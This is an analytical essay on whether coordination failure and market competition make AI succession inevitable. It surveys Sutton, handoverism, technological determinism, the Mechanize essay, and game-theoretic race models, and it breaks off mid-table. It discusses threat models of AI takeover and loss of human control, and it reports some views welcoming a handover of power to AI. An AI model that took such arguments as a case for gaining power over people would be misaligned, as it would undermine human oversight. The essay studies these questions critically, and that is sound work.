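# Do coordination failure and market competition make AI succession inevitable?

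## The argument that AI succession cannot be avoided

AI succession is a future in which AI systems, not humans, hold most of the world's resources and make the decisions that shape it. Some AI researchers and company founders predict that this will happen whatever people want. They argue mainly that humanity cannot agree to stop building more capable AI, and that markets reward whoever hands the most work and authority to it. Their critics, some of whom also build AI, reply that people still have a choice.

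Kevin Warwick, a British robotics researcher, argued in 1997 that machines would become more intelligent than people, that economic incentives and arms races would push people to give them more and more autonomy, and that a machine takeover was therefore almost inevitable. In the autumn of 2026 the idea became the subject of a public dispute under the name "handoverism". Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes handoverism as the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. A developer at one of the big AI laboratories told her that he did not prefer this outcome but saw no other once superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point".

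### What counts as succession

The definition has two parts, resources and decisions, and many dramatic changes satisfy neither. If a hospital's doctors consult an AI system about every patient, the doctors still make the decisions and people still own the hospital. Even mass automation is not succession in itself, because machines could do nearly all paid work while people owned the machines, collected the income and voted on the laws.

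Extinction is also distinct from succession. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone and leave no AI system in charge, while under the handover that Teslo describes, people live on in comfort but no longer choose where their civilisation goes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement comes closest to succession, and it does not require AI systems to be hostile.

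People who rely on AI lose power to it when they can no longer take back what they have handed over. Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI to buy its stock. The chain is using the system as a tool if people set the goals and make the decisions, as when a buyer asks it to compare suppliers and then picks one. The chain has delegated the job if the system does all of it, including placing the orders, but a manager can still overrule it or give the work back to staff. The chain has ceded power once nobody can take the job back in practice, even if a manager still has the password and the legal authority. That could happen if the buyers have left, no one remembers how the contracts work, and the shelves would empty within days of a shutdown.

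*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes the same test, asking whether people can reverse delegation in practice rather than whether they keep a nominal right to do so. To keep delegation reversible, it recommends fallback systems that work independently, staff who keep the old skills, and tested transition procedures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, does not treat deferring to an AI system as inherently a problem or as a sign of disempowerment in itself. One supermarket chain that cannot operate without its software is badly run, but succession would mean the same dependence across most of the economy and government.

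### Richard Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (a method by which programs learn from rewards through trial and error), gave four reasons to expect AI succession in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world; that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; that they will not stop at human level and will reach superintelligence; and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. "Put all that together and it's sort of inevitable," he concluded. He made the same four points that month in a Shanghai keynote, where, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he spoke of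 a natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents.

Sutton's prediction is broader than the usual summary of it, because he expects succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", meaning people who extend their own abilities with machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly wrote in a 2017 essay, quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, that humanity can either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way) or merge with it. Émile Torres, a critic of both visions, insists in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that they differ, because many people who look forward to a posthuman world want transformed versions of themselves in it and reject the idea of AI heirs. Because Sutton's prediction covers both outcomes, it is more likely to come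 true than a prediction of either one alone. If people with brain implants ran the world in 2200, he would have been right, but AI succession, as defined above, would not have happened.

Sutton gives the least support for the step from intelligence to power. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, by Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, recounts an objection that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google put to him at a Toronto conference in 2023. Agüera y Arcas said that the historical record holds virtually no case of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is a better objection to extinction than to succession, because humans have left gorillas alive but still decide what happens to their forests. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more directly that intelligence is not an amount of power. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world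 only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than humans in the same sense. This is a fair defence of the claim that superhuman AI is possible, but it does not show that the most intelligent party ends up with the property, since the cleverest people in a country rarely own most of it. The argument also has to explain how intelligence leads to ownership and command, and its defenders mostly say that this happens through competition.

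### The argument as four premises

With competition written in, the case looks like this:

1. People can build AI that outperforms the best humans at almost everything.
2. Humanity cannot agree to stop.
3. Competition rewards those who hand the most work and power to AI.
4. Any restraint that people do achieve will not last.

Therefore AI systems will come to hold most resources and make the decisions that shape the world.

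Premise 1 is reasonable to grant, and everything below assumes it. The argument depends on it, because without highly capable AI there would be no successor. Sutton puts the odds of something like human-level general AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He regards today's language models as a dead end and expects such AI to come from systems that learn from experience. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks that AI is about to automate AI research and that billions of agents better than the best humans at almost everything could soon follow.

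The concession covers only what people *can* build. Sutton predicts that researchers *will* work out intelligence and *will* not stop at human level, which already assumes that nobody intervenes. That assumption belongs to premise 2.

In most versions of the argument, coordination failure and market competition reinforce each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which several governments recognise the danger and sign agreements to limit automation. Countries that cheat gain global market share, the economies of those that comply shrink, and the agreements fail. Nobody revolts, because houses and food get cheaper. The scenario is coherent, but it assumes that cheating brings a decisive advantage, which is the point in dispute.

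Armies face a similar pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators, because refusing to adopt them would look irresponsible. The paper still treats the outcome as open. It suggests that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, which would give rivals a shared interest in a rule requiring human control.

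The conclusion needs the first and third premises, plus either the second or the fourth. If humanity never agrees to stop, it does not matter how long agreements last. If humanity does agree, the argument works only if the agreement breaks down. The reward for handing over control is indispensable because without it, people could go on using superhuman AI as a tool even if it became widespread.

Premise 3 also combines two claims that may not both be true, since a market may reward a firm for handing over *work* to AI without rewarding it for handing over *power*. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants well before they compete with autonomous agents. Such a team might beat its rivals while its human members kept the final say. The paper also warns that a team might win on efficiency while the values in its output drifted away from those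 of the people involved. Jan Kulveit and co-authors have argued that this kind of drift could add up to a gradual loss of human influence over whole societies.

### What "inevitable" can mean

Suppose four students share a flat, and one of them predicts that the kitchen will be filthy by June. She could mean that it will be filthy whatever anyone does, which is strong inevitability. She could mean that it will be filthy unless the four agree on a cleaning rota and keep to it, which is conditional inevitability. Or she could mean that a rota would help for a while, but that sooner or later it will lapse and the kitchen will be filthy, which is eventual inevitability.

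The strong version of the claim is that no law, treaty or common decision could prevent AI succession even if everyone complied, just as four diligent cleaners cannot keep a floor dry if a pipe leaks faster than they can mop. Sutton's argument does not show this. It relies on the absence of a world authority, which is a fact about how people have organised themselves so far. That absence is much better evidence that people probably will not agree than that no agreement would work.

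The conditional version of the argument needs evidence on whether firms and states cede power to AI when nothing holds them back. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a mathematical result of this form. In its model, AI stays aligned with human interests only while humans keep correcting it. As the number of AI instances grows, each one receives a smaller share of that correction. Free riding also weakens alignment, because people who leave the correction to others stop favouring aligned systems over the rest. If AI can also multiply without human help and faster than humans, the human population falls to zero with probability one. This outcome is extinction, which is harsher than succession. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and taxes, laws and inspectorates exist to reduce free riding, so someone can accept the proof and still campaign for a treaty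 to prevent this outcome.

Whether a restraint on AI must eventually collapse depends on how the yearly risk of collapse changes over time. If that risk is the same chance $p$ every year, the chance that the restraint survives $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$, which approaches zero however small $p$ is. At 2 per cent a year, it is about 36 per cent after fifty years and 13 per cent after a hundred. But if enforcement improves, so that the yearly risk starts at 2 per cent and falls steadily, halving every decade, the chance that the restraint *never* collapses is about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that rules get broken is not enough to prove that restraint must fail in the end. Anyone who claims this also needs a long, dated record showing that the yearly risk does not fall too quickly.

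The kitchen analogy is misleading in one respect. Flatmates who neglect the cleaning can do it the next day, but by definition people can't take back ceded power, so one complete failure would be enough for AI succession.

### Stopping, slowing and steering

Even if nobody can stop AI development, people may still be able to affect it. Stopping means ending work on superhuman AI, either alone or through a moratorium, an agreed halt until stated conditions are met. People who want to stop disagree about which approach to take. Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the strategy of stopping whether or not rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander opposes this strategy but supports a global pause, which he thinks will probably not happen. Mowshowitz considers it obvious that anyone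 helping to build something that might kill everyone should quit.

Slowing, or pacing, means continuing development at a speed that safety work can match. Christiano wants companies to slow down now, until they have the security and risk management they would need to slow down sharply later.

Steering concerns what people build and how much authority they give it. Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps but still argued for steering, comparing AI to children whom parents raise with sound values and without a fixed career in mind. Sutton conceded that succession could turn out well or badly, and said that people should seek voluntary rather than imposed change. The two men discussed how to steer *within* succession, but steering could also prevent it if people built superhuman AI and kept ownership and final decisions for themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* allows for something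 close to this, with a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems. Mowshowitz is unpersuaded. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he writes that the only way to avoid handover he knows of that is not at least as doomed is to leave superintelligent AI unbuilt.

### Who defends the claim and who rejects it

The British philosopher Nick Land sees capitalism itself as a process driving towards artificial superintelligence and the end of the human species, according to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay on him. The biophysicist Gregory Stock writes in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that precautions such as slowing AI advances "will obviously never happen", because they run against what AI companies do every day. The founders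 of the start-up Mechanize say that people can only hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it.

On the other side, Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) explains talk of inevitability as a story that spreads because it relieves the discomfort of people who build something they fear. One reader fairly complained that Kulveit had psychologised his opponents before answering them, since a comforting belief can still be true. Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), describes the race between developers as partly manufactured and calls on American voters and their representatives to take control away from the AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, who both work on AI safety, reject handover as a goal, though Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. Torres points out in *Would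 the Singularity Foment War?* that hardly anyone wants AI to run the world. This is surely close to the truth, but according to the coordination-failure argument, succession could happen even if nobody wanted it.

Sutton took part in a 2023 discussion that produced a milder view. Rifat lists among the points of agreement that technological development often appears to follow an inevitable path, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can change its direction.

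## Whether technology follows a fixed course

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If this were wholly true, no treaty could change whether AI succession happens, and predicting it would not require studying treaties or markets. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum has more influence. Most of the best-known determinists hold a weaker view than the strong form or attach a condition to it.

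### Ellul, Heilbroner and Winner

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, made the most sweeping case that technology follows a fixed course in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about "technique", meaning every method, in any field, that people have worked out by reason and that is the most efficient of its time. This includes bookkeeping and propaganda as well as engines. Ellul thought technique leaves people no choice. He argued that once someone has measured which of two methods works better, nobody seriously defends the other, and that once surgeons can perform a new operation, they do. He also thought technique grows without a plan, through thousands of small improvements by people who never see the whole. But he denied being a fatalist, explaining in a foreword for American readers that he was describing what would happen if people gave up resisting.

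Robert Heilbroner, an American economist, asked a narrower question in his article "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner asked whether the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, and thought it did. His evidence was that inventors in different places often make the same discovery at about the same time, that they hardly ever leap far ahead of their age, and that informed people can roughly foresee the next steps. The order depends on what people know and what their workshops can make, since nobody can build a good steam engine without the tools to bore a true cylinder. He was more cautious about whether the steam-mill also brings the capitalist. Machines require a certain kind of workforce and supervision, but a society's politics and values affect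 how it responds. He saw determinism as a problem of a particular era, in which people have unleashed technical change but have only crude means of guiding it.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the fear that technology has escaped control, and explained it without assuming that machines have minds of their own. Large systems have effects that no one intended, people adjust to those effects, and over many adjustments society drifts somewhere nobody chose. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a school might buy software to record attendance and end up judging its teachers by whatever the software can record. People could cede power to AI in a similar way, without anyone deciding to. But this kind of drift depends on inattention, and people who notice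 it can try to stop it.

### Competition as a filter

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation for why a society that notices the drift and dislikes it can't simply do without the technology. He complained that scholars use the term "technological determinism" mainly to dismiss claims they dislike, and he separated the idea that technology has its own momentum from the idea that it shapes society. He also argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right at different scales. A historian who follows one laboratory for three years sees choices everywhere, while someone who compares continents over millennia sees farming, then cities, then states.

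He called his mechanism "military-economic adaptationism". Groups differ in their tools and in how they organise themselves, and some of these differences bring wealth or military strength. Rivals copy the stronger group or lose trade, land or independence to it. Over time, the arrangements that remain are the ones that gave an advantage, whether or not anyone wanted them. If one of two neighbouring kingdoms builds railways and can move its army to the border in two days instead of two weeks, the other king must build them too or risk his throne, even if he detests them. The winning arrangement need not improve people's lives. Skeletons suggest that early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers they displaced, but farming could feed more soldiers.

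Marxists have used the same idea to repair their theory of history. Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, argues that countries and cultures have always competed, both economically and in war, and that more advanced technology raises a society's chance of surviving.

There is some evidence that the filter works. *Technological Change and the International System* found that over the past two hundred years, states adopted new technology faster when power in the world was less concentrated. Governments also tended to promote new technology when they worried about rising foreign competition. So the pressure Dafoe describes is real, and its strength varies with the political situation. However, the study measured how power was distributed among states, so we cannot infer from it whether an agreement among rivals would relieve the pressure as concentrated power does.

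I think this is the strongest argument that a determinist has, and it is conditional.

 

Competition forces rivals to copy one another only when there are several of them and they cannot trust one another. If they could bind themselves to a common rule, none would have to copy the others to survive. Competition also favours whatever makes a state or a firm strong, but we cannot tell from the history of railways whether that means handing power to AI or only giving it work.

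### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They founded Mechanize to automate the whole economy, and they compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. People can ban one technology or push another, they write, but humanity will still develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. They accept that people can delay a technology, so they claim only that it will eventually arrive. They consider full automation inevitable because they expect AI that does every human job to outcompete tools that still need a person, but they do not make the same claim about AI succession.

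Their evidence comes from the history of invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran their jet engines a month apart in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom they quote, thought it normal in science for several people to make the same discovery, and thought the discoveries made only once needed explaining. More recently, by their estimate, enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

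They also compare societies that developed without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been isolated from each other for more than ten thousand years. Both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids around plazas, understood zero and used currency. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that certain technologies and social structures must appear at a given stage of development.

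### What simultaneous invention proves

Simultaneous discovery shows that inventions tend to come soon after their prerequisites and that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, people would still have had the telephone, thanks to Gray. This is a reason to doubt that an engineer could stop AI by resigning, but it does not show that a whole society cannot stop. Hall and Héroult, who independently found the same way to make aluminium, drew on the same chemistry and worked in industrial economies where a cheap process would earn its inventor a fortune. Their case shows that removing one of many people looking for something makes little difference. It does not show what happens when everyone agrees to stop looking, which a moratorium would require. The historical record is also skewed, because historians can count the inventions that two people made at once but not those that were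 possible and that nobody made.

An invention also has to find users. Alex Roland, a historian of war whom Jedlička cites, compares a new technology to a door that people first decide to open and then decide whether to walk through. Whittle patented his engine in 1930 but spent years without much official support. The date of an invention doesn't determine who controls it either, and AI succession is a prediction about control. The United States and Britain adopted the same telephone, but a private company came to run most of the American network, while the Post Office came to run most of the British one.

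Even the prerequisites for a technology depend on choices. The computing power for GPT-4 existed because companies had paid for it. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that Google published the research behind today's language models when secrecy would have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago, who co-founded a start-up that builds AI to work for individual people, believes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can demonstrate a figure like that, but it is plausible that these choices sped up its development. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so progress continues at the same pace only if a society keeps choosing to spend more on research.

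### The wheel in Mesoamerica

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that civilisations made independently. Drago answers that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. He also notes that Greeks built a machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

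A determinist can concede all of this and still have a good case. Perhaps a handcart was not worth the trouble on steep tracks, and a gap of a thousand years is short compared with the ten thousand years the two hemispheres were separated. Both still developed farming, cities and tax collectors, which is remarkable, and Drago himself acknowledges that similar forces shaped them.

But a gap of a thousand years matters a great deal to a forecast about this century. Carts also came to Mexico through conquest. The Aztecs lacked steel weapons, guns and ocean-going ships too, and the Spanish destroyed their state within about two years of landing, with the help of smallpox and local allies. This fits Dafoe's filter much better than a sequence of inventions that unfolds everywhere by itself.

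Those allies also weaken the claim about social structures. Cortés reported to his king that Tlaxcala, a neighbour and enemy of the Aztecs, had no single overlord and reminded him of Venice and Genoa. The Tlaxcalans had much the same crops and tools as the Aztecs but arranged power differently. This is the part of the comparison most relevant to who would be in charge in a world with advanced AI.

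### Whether evidence could count against determinism

Drago also argues that the thesis cannot be refuted. Its defenders can say that any technology that arrives was inevitable, and that any that doesn't either offered no decisive advantage or is still on its way. He notes that Barnett and colleagues first write that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, but later defend this only for technologies that bring quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute.

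Determinists can best answer this by saying in advance which technology would give a large advantage, to whom and how soon, and then seeing whether rivals who are able to build it do so. The thesis could fail that test, and AI is a fair case to try it on, since people predicted its advantages long before it had them. The finding that states adopt technology faster when power is more dispersed comes close to such a test. It supports determinism, but only the claim that competition drives adoption, which speeds up and slows down as competition does. Because history happens only once, nobody has found a way to test whether the future would be the same whatever people chose.

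Critics of determinism also have a weakness, which Winner has admitted. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a later essay in which he complained that scholars' theories of how society shapes technology help reconstruct past choices but seem "distinctly impotent" about present ones. The Maya could have used carts, but this doesn't prove that anyone can hold back AI.

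Jan Kulveit objects to the Mechanize essay on different grounds. He says humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present but that this can change, and he thinks civilisation is moving towards acting more on purpose. A civilisation that did so could choose its own route through the possible technologies. This is close to Heilbroner's remark about crude means of guidance, but Kulveit hopes the means will improve. The determinist's best answer is that if a civilisation needs centuries to learn to act on purpose and AI needs only decades to develop, the civilisation will learn too late. Kulveit half accepts this, since he describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

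In the discussion that followed, a 2023 forecast by Barnett came up, in which people retire from work and gradually cede power to AI. He gave it at most a 50% chance at the time, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the outcome and find ways to soften it. Barnett responded that he still largely agreed with the forecast, but that a peaceful and lawful transfer of power would probably be good, or at least neutral. So Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, had himself described a way people might change technology's course.

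### How belief in inevitability can bring about what it predicts

Some predictions affect whether they come true. Jedlička cites Merton's example of a financially sound bank that fails because its customers come to believe it is failing and all withdraw their money.

Fisher and Severini find the same danger in predictions about AI. They trace the argument to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who declared in 1983 that a technological singularity, a point beyond which machines transform human life past recognition, was inevitable. Ten years later he added a reason drawn from human nature: there was so much to gain from being first that people would stop at nothing. Anyone who believes this has a motive to race, because holding back would only mean coming second. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors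 believed it was. They also suspect that believers' opinions are later cited as evidence for the prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based the timeline in his influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* on surveys of experts, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

The same thing can happen among employees. Suppose a project needs thirty of the hundred engineers able to do the work, and all hundred think it is a bad idea. If each engineer expects the others to join, refusing looks pointless and she may as well take the salary, so the project goes ahead. If each expects nearly all the others to refuse, her own refusal might be enough to stop the project, so it may never start. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, and Drago thinks its talk of inevitability is a recruiting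 pitch in a field so short of talent that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. He adds that people who thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. But one can coherently work to hasten something that would have happened anyway, and Barnett and colleagues want automation to come sooner for the sake of medical cures and material abundance.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can remove options from lawmakers' discussions. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, and found that the inevitability of AI was a recurring theme. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee,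 said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach points out that the industry's case was contradictory, because its representatives described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that heavy regulation might stall it.

Her study shows that the idea was current in the Senate, but not that it stopped any bill. She worked alone, chose representative passages and did not count how often each view came up. Witnesses who had called for a pause, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also testified. Blumenthal's remark might be a forecast about politics rather than a belief about technology. But it is odd for him to make that forecast as if he were a bystander, because legislators are among the few people who can pass laws to control AI development.

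Determinist language does not always lead to passivity. Senator Bernie Sanders warned in October 2025 that AI could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years, and he proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. Technology and Society objects that he speaks of AI as an outside force that people must adapt to. His main remedies fit that description, since they would change working hours and taxes but leave decisions about the technology to its makers. Voters have little reason to debate a technology they think they cannot refuse, which may be part of what Dotson (2015) has in mind when he notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism.

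A warning about a technology can also speed up its development. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, though Germany turned out never to have mounted a sustained effort of its own. Fear that Germany might get the bomb first was enough for Roosevelt to act, whether or not he thought the bomb inevitable, and that fear was reasonable given what he knew.

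All of this is evidence against strong inevitability. If people's beliefs about AI can speed it up, the outcome depends on what they do. Conditional inevitability could still hold, because people may believe in the race because their rivals really are racing. Beliefs about AI can also hold it back. Jedlička argues that forecasts of a gradual loss of human power include feedback that makes the loss worse but omit the opposition that the prospect would provoke. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. If enough people took a prediction of succession seriously, they might prevent it from coming true.

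## What kind of race AI development is

Humanity may fail to stop building more capable AI because each government and company fears what its rivals will do if it stops alone. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which a group would do better if every member gave something up, but each member is tempted to leave the sacrifice to the others. People solve some of these problems and not others, depending largely on how much a member can gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a way to work out that gain in the case of AI.

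### Two bakers and a day off

Two bakers in a village both want Sundays off. If both close, customers buy their bread on Saturday and neither baker loses money. If only one opens, she takes the other's customers. If both open, each keeps her own customers and neither gets the day off.

A baker's best response is the choice that serves her best given what the other baker does. An outcome is stable when each baker is making her best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing her choice alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium. Both bakers may dislike a stable outcome.

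Suppose each baker would rather win the other's customers than rest on Sunday. If her rival closes, she opens to win those customers, and if her rival opens, she opens to keep her own. Both therefore work every Sunday, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to close won't hold, because each baker gains by breaking it. They need something that makes opening less profitable, such as a fine from the village council.

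Now suppose each baker values her rest more than extra customers, but would rather work than lose the customers she has. She closes if she expects her rival to close and opens if she expects her rival to open, so it is stable for both to close or for both to open. This is a trust dilemma. Neither baker wants to cheat, so seeing the other shop closed on a Sunday morning might be enough to reassure her.

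People who think a moratorium on superintelligence is hopeless usually treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. After the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition in October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral halt would give China an enormous advantage. He pointed to the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote him as an example of the view they set out to test. His facts show that the two countries are rivals, but rivalry alone does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

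### When racing can ruin both sides

In this invented example, two equal rivals can each race towards superintelligence or pause until they can build it safely. The pause is a form of pacing, since somebody still builds the system in the end. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. Each racer independently has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, such as losing control of the system, which wipes out the prize and gives each side a payoff of $-C$. If $C$ is 1, a disaster is as much worse than a safe loss as a safe win is better. If there is no disaster, rivals who make the same choice each win half the time, and a lone racer always wins.

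If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, it has an 85 per cent chance of the prize and a 15 per cent chance of disaster, while the one that pauses cannot win but faces the same risk of disaster. If both race, they avoid disaster only if neither causes one, which happens 72.25 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85), and each then has an even chance of the prize.

| What happens | Expected payoff | $C=1$ | $C=2.6$ | $C=4$ |
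|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| You race alone | 0.85 − 0.15$C$ | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.361 − 0.2775$C$ | 0.08 | −0.36 | −0.75 |
| You pause alone | −0.15$C$ | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.60 |

When $C$ is 1, racing is the better reply whether the rival pauses (0.70 against 0.50) or races (0.08 against −0.15). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it holds for any $C$ below 2.33. When $C$ is 4, pausing is the better reply in both cases. Pausing is better even against a rival who races, because a second racer would raise the chance of disaster from 15 per cent to nearly 28. Pausing remains the better reply in both cases for any $C$ above 2.83.

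When the cost of a disaster is between 2.33 and 2.83, the rivals face a trust dilemma. At 2.6, each government does best by doing what the other does, and should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to pause. The prize is worth the same in all three columns, so the rivalry is no milder in the last than in the first. Only the cost of a disaster changes, and that determines whether a mutual pause can last.

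### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began this line of work with a model of $n$ teams, each with a skill level between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The teams also feel enmity $e$ towards each other, from 0 (they do not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

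When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. With two bitter enemies ($e=1$) and $\mu=1$, that is 50 per cent. With five it is 80 per cent. If the two enemies become half as hostile, it falls to zero. The formula gives a reason to merge projects and calm hostility, and the three researchers recommend both.

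Their most surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two enemies learn each other's skill, because the stronger team then knows how small its lead is and cuts its precautions to protect it. This is not a reason to oppose inspections under an agreement, since the bakers need to know only whether a rival is keeping its word, not what it could do.

In this model a success is worth 1 and a disaster 0, so a team can never lose more from a disaster than the prize is worth. For teams at maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse than losing the race, which makes reckless racing much easier to produce. That limit on losses was a reasonable simplification for competing laboratories, but for governments that risk extinction it understates the main reason to stop.

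### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues removed that limit. Their May 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, models two states that can race or pause. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, so they have an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the formulas.

The result depends on four quantities. The capability gap $\Delta$ measures how far one state leads in things like computing power and research. The winner's advantage $W$ runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. $C$ is again the cost of losing control of the system, measured against a safe win worth 1. Technological uncertainty $\sigma$ determines how much luck decides the race. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

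$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

so equal rivals have even chances, and a leader's chance approaches certainty as its lead grows. A state that races carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, and it gains speed worth an extra 0.15 on the scale of $\Delta$. A state that pauses carries no risk.

From this the paper derives two thresholds for each state. Let $L$ be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, $s$ the level of safety of a racer (0.85), and $B=(1-s)/\sigma$. Pausing is the better reply to a rival who *pauses* when

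$$C>\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)L-1$$

and the better reply to a rival who *races* when

$$C>\frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)L-1.$$

The two states' thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. Putting some values into the formulas shows how the worlds shift:

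| Situation | Preemption | Middle range | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | $C$ below 1.59 | Trust, 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| The same, but $W=0.7$ | below 0.81 | Trust, 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |
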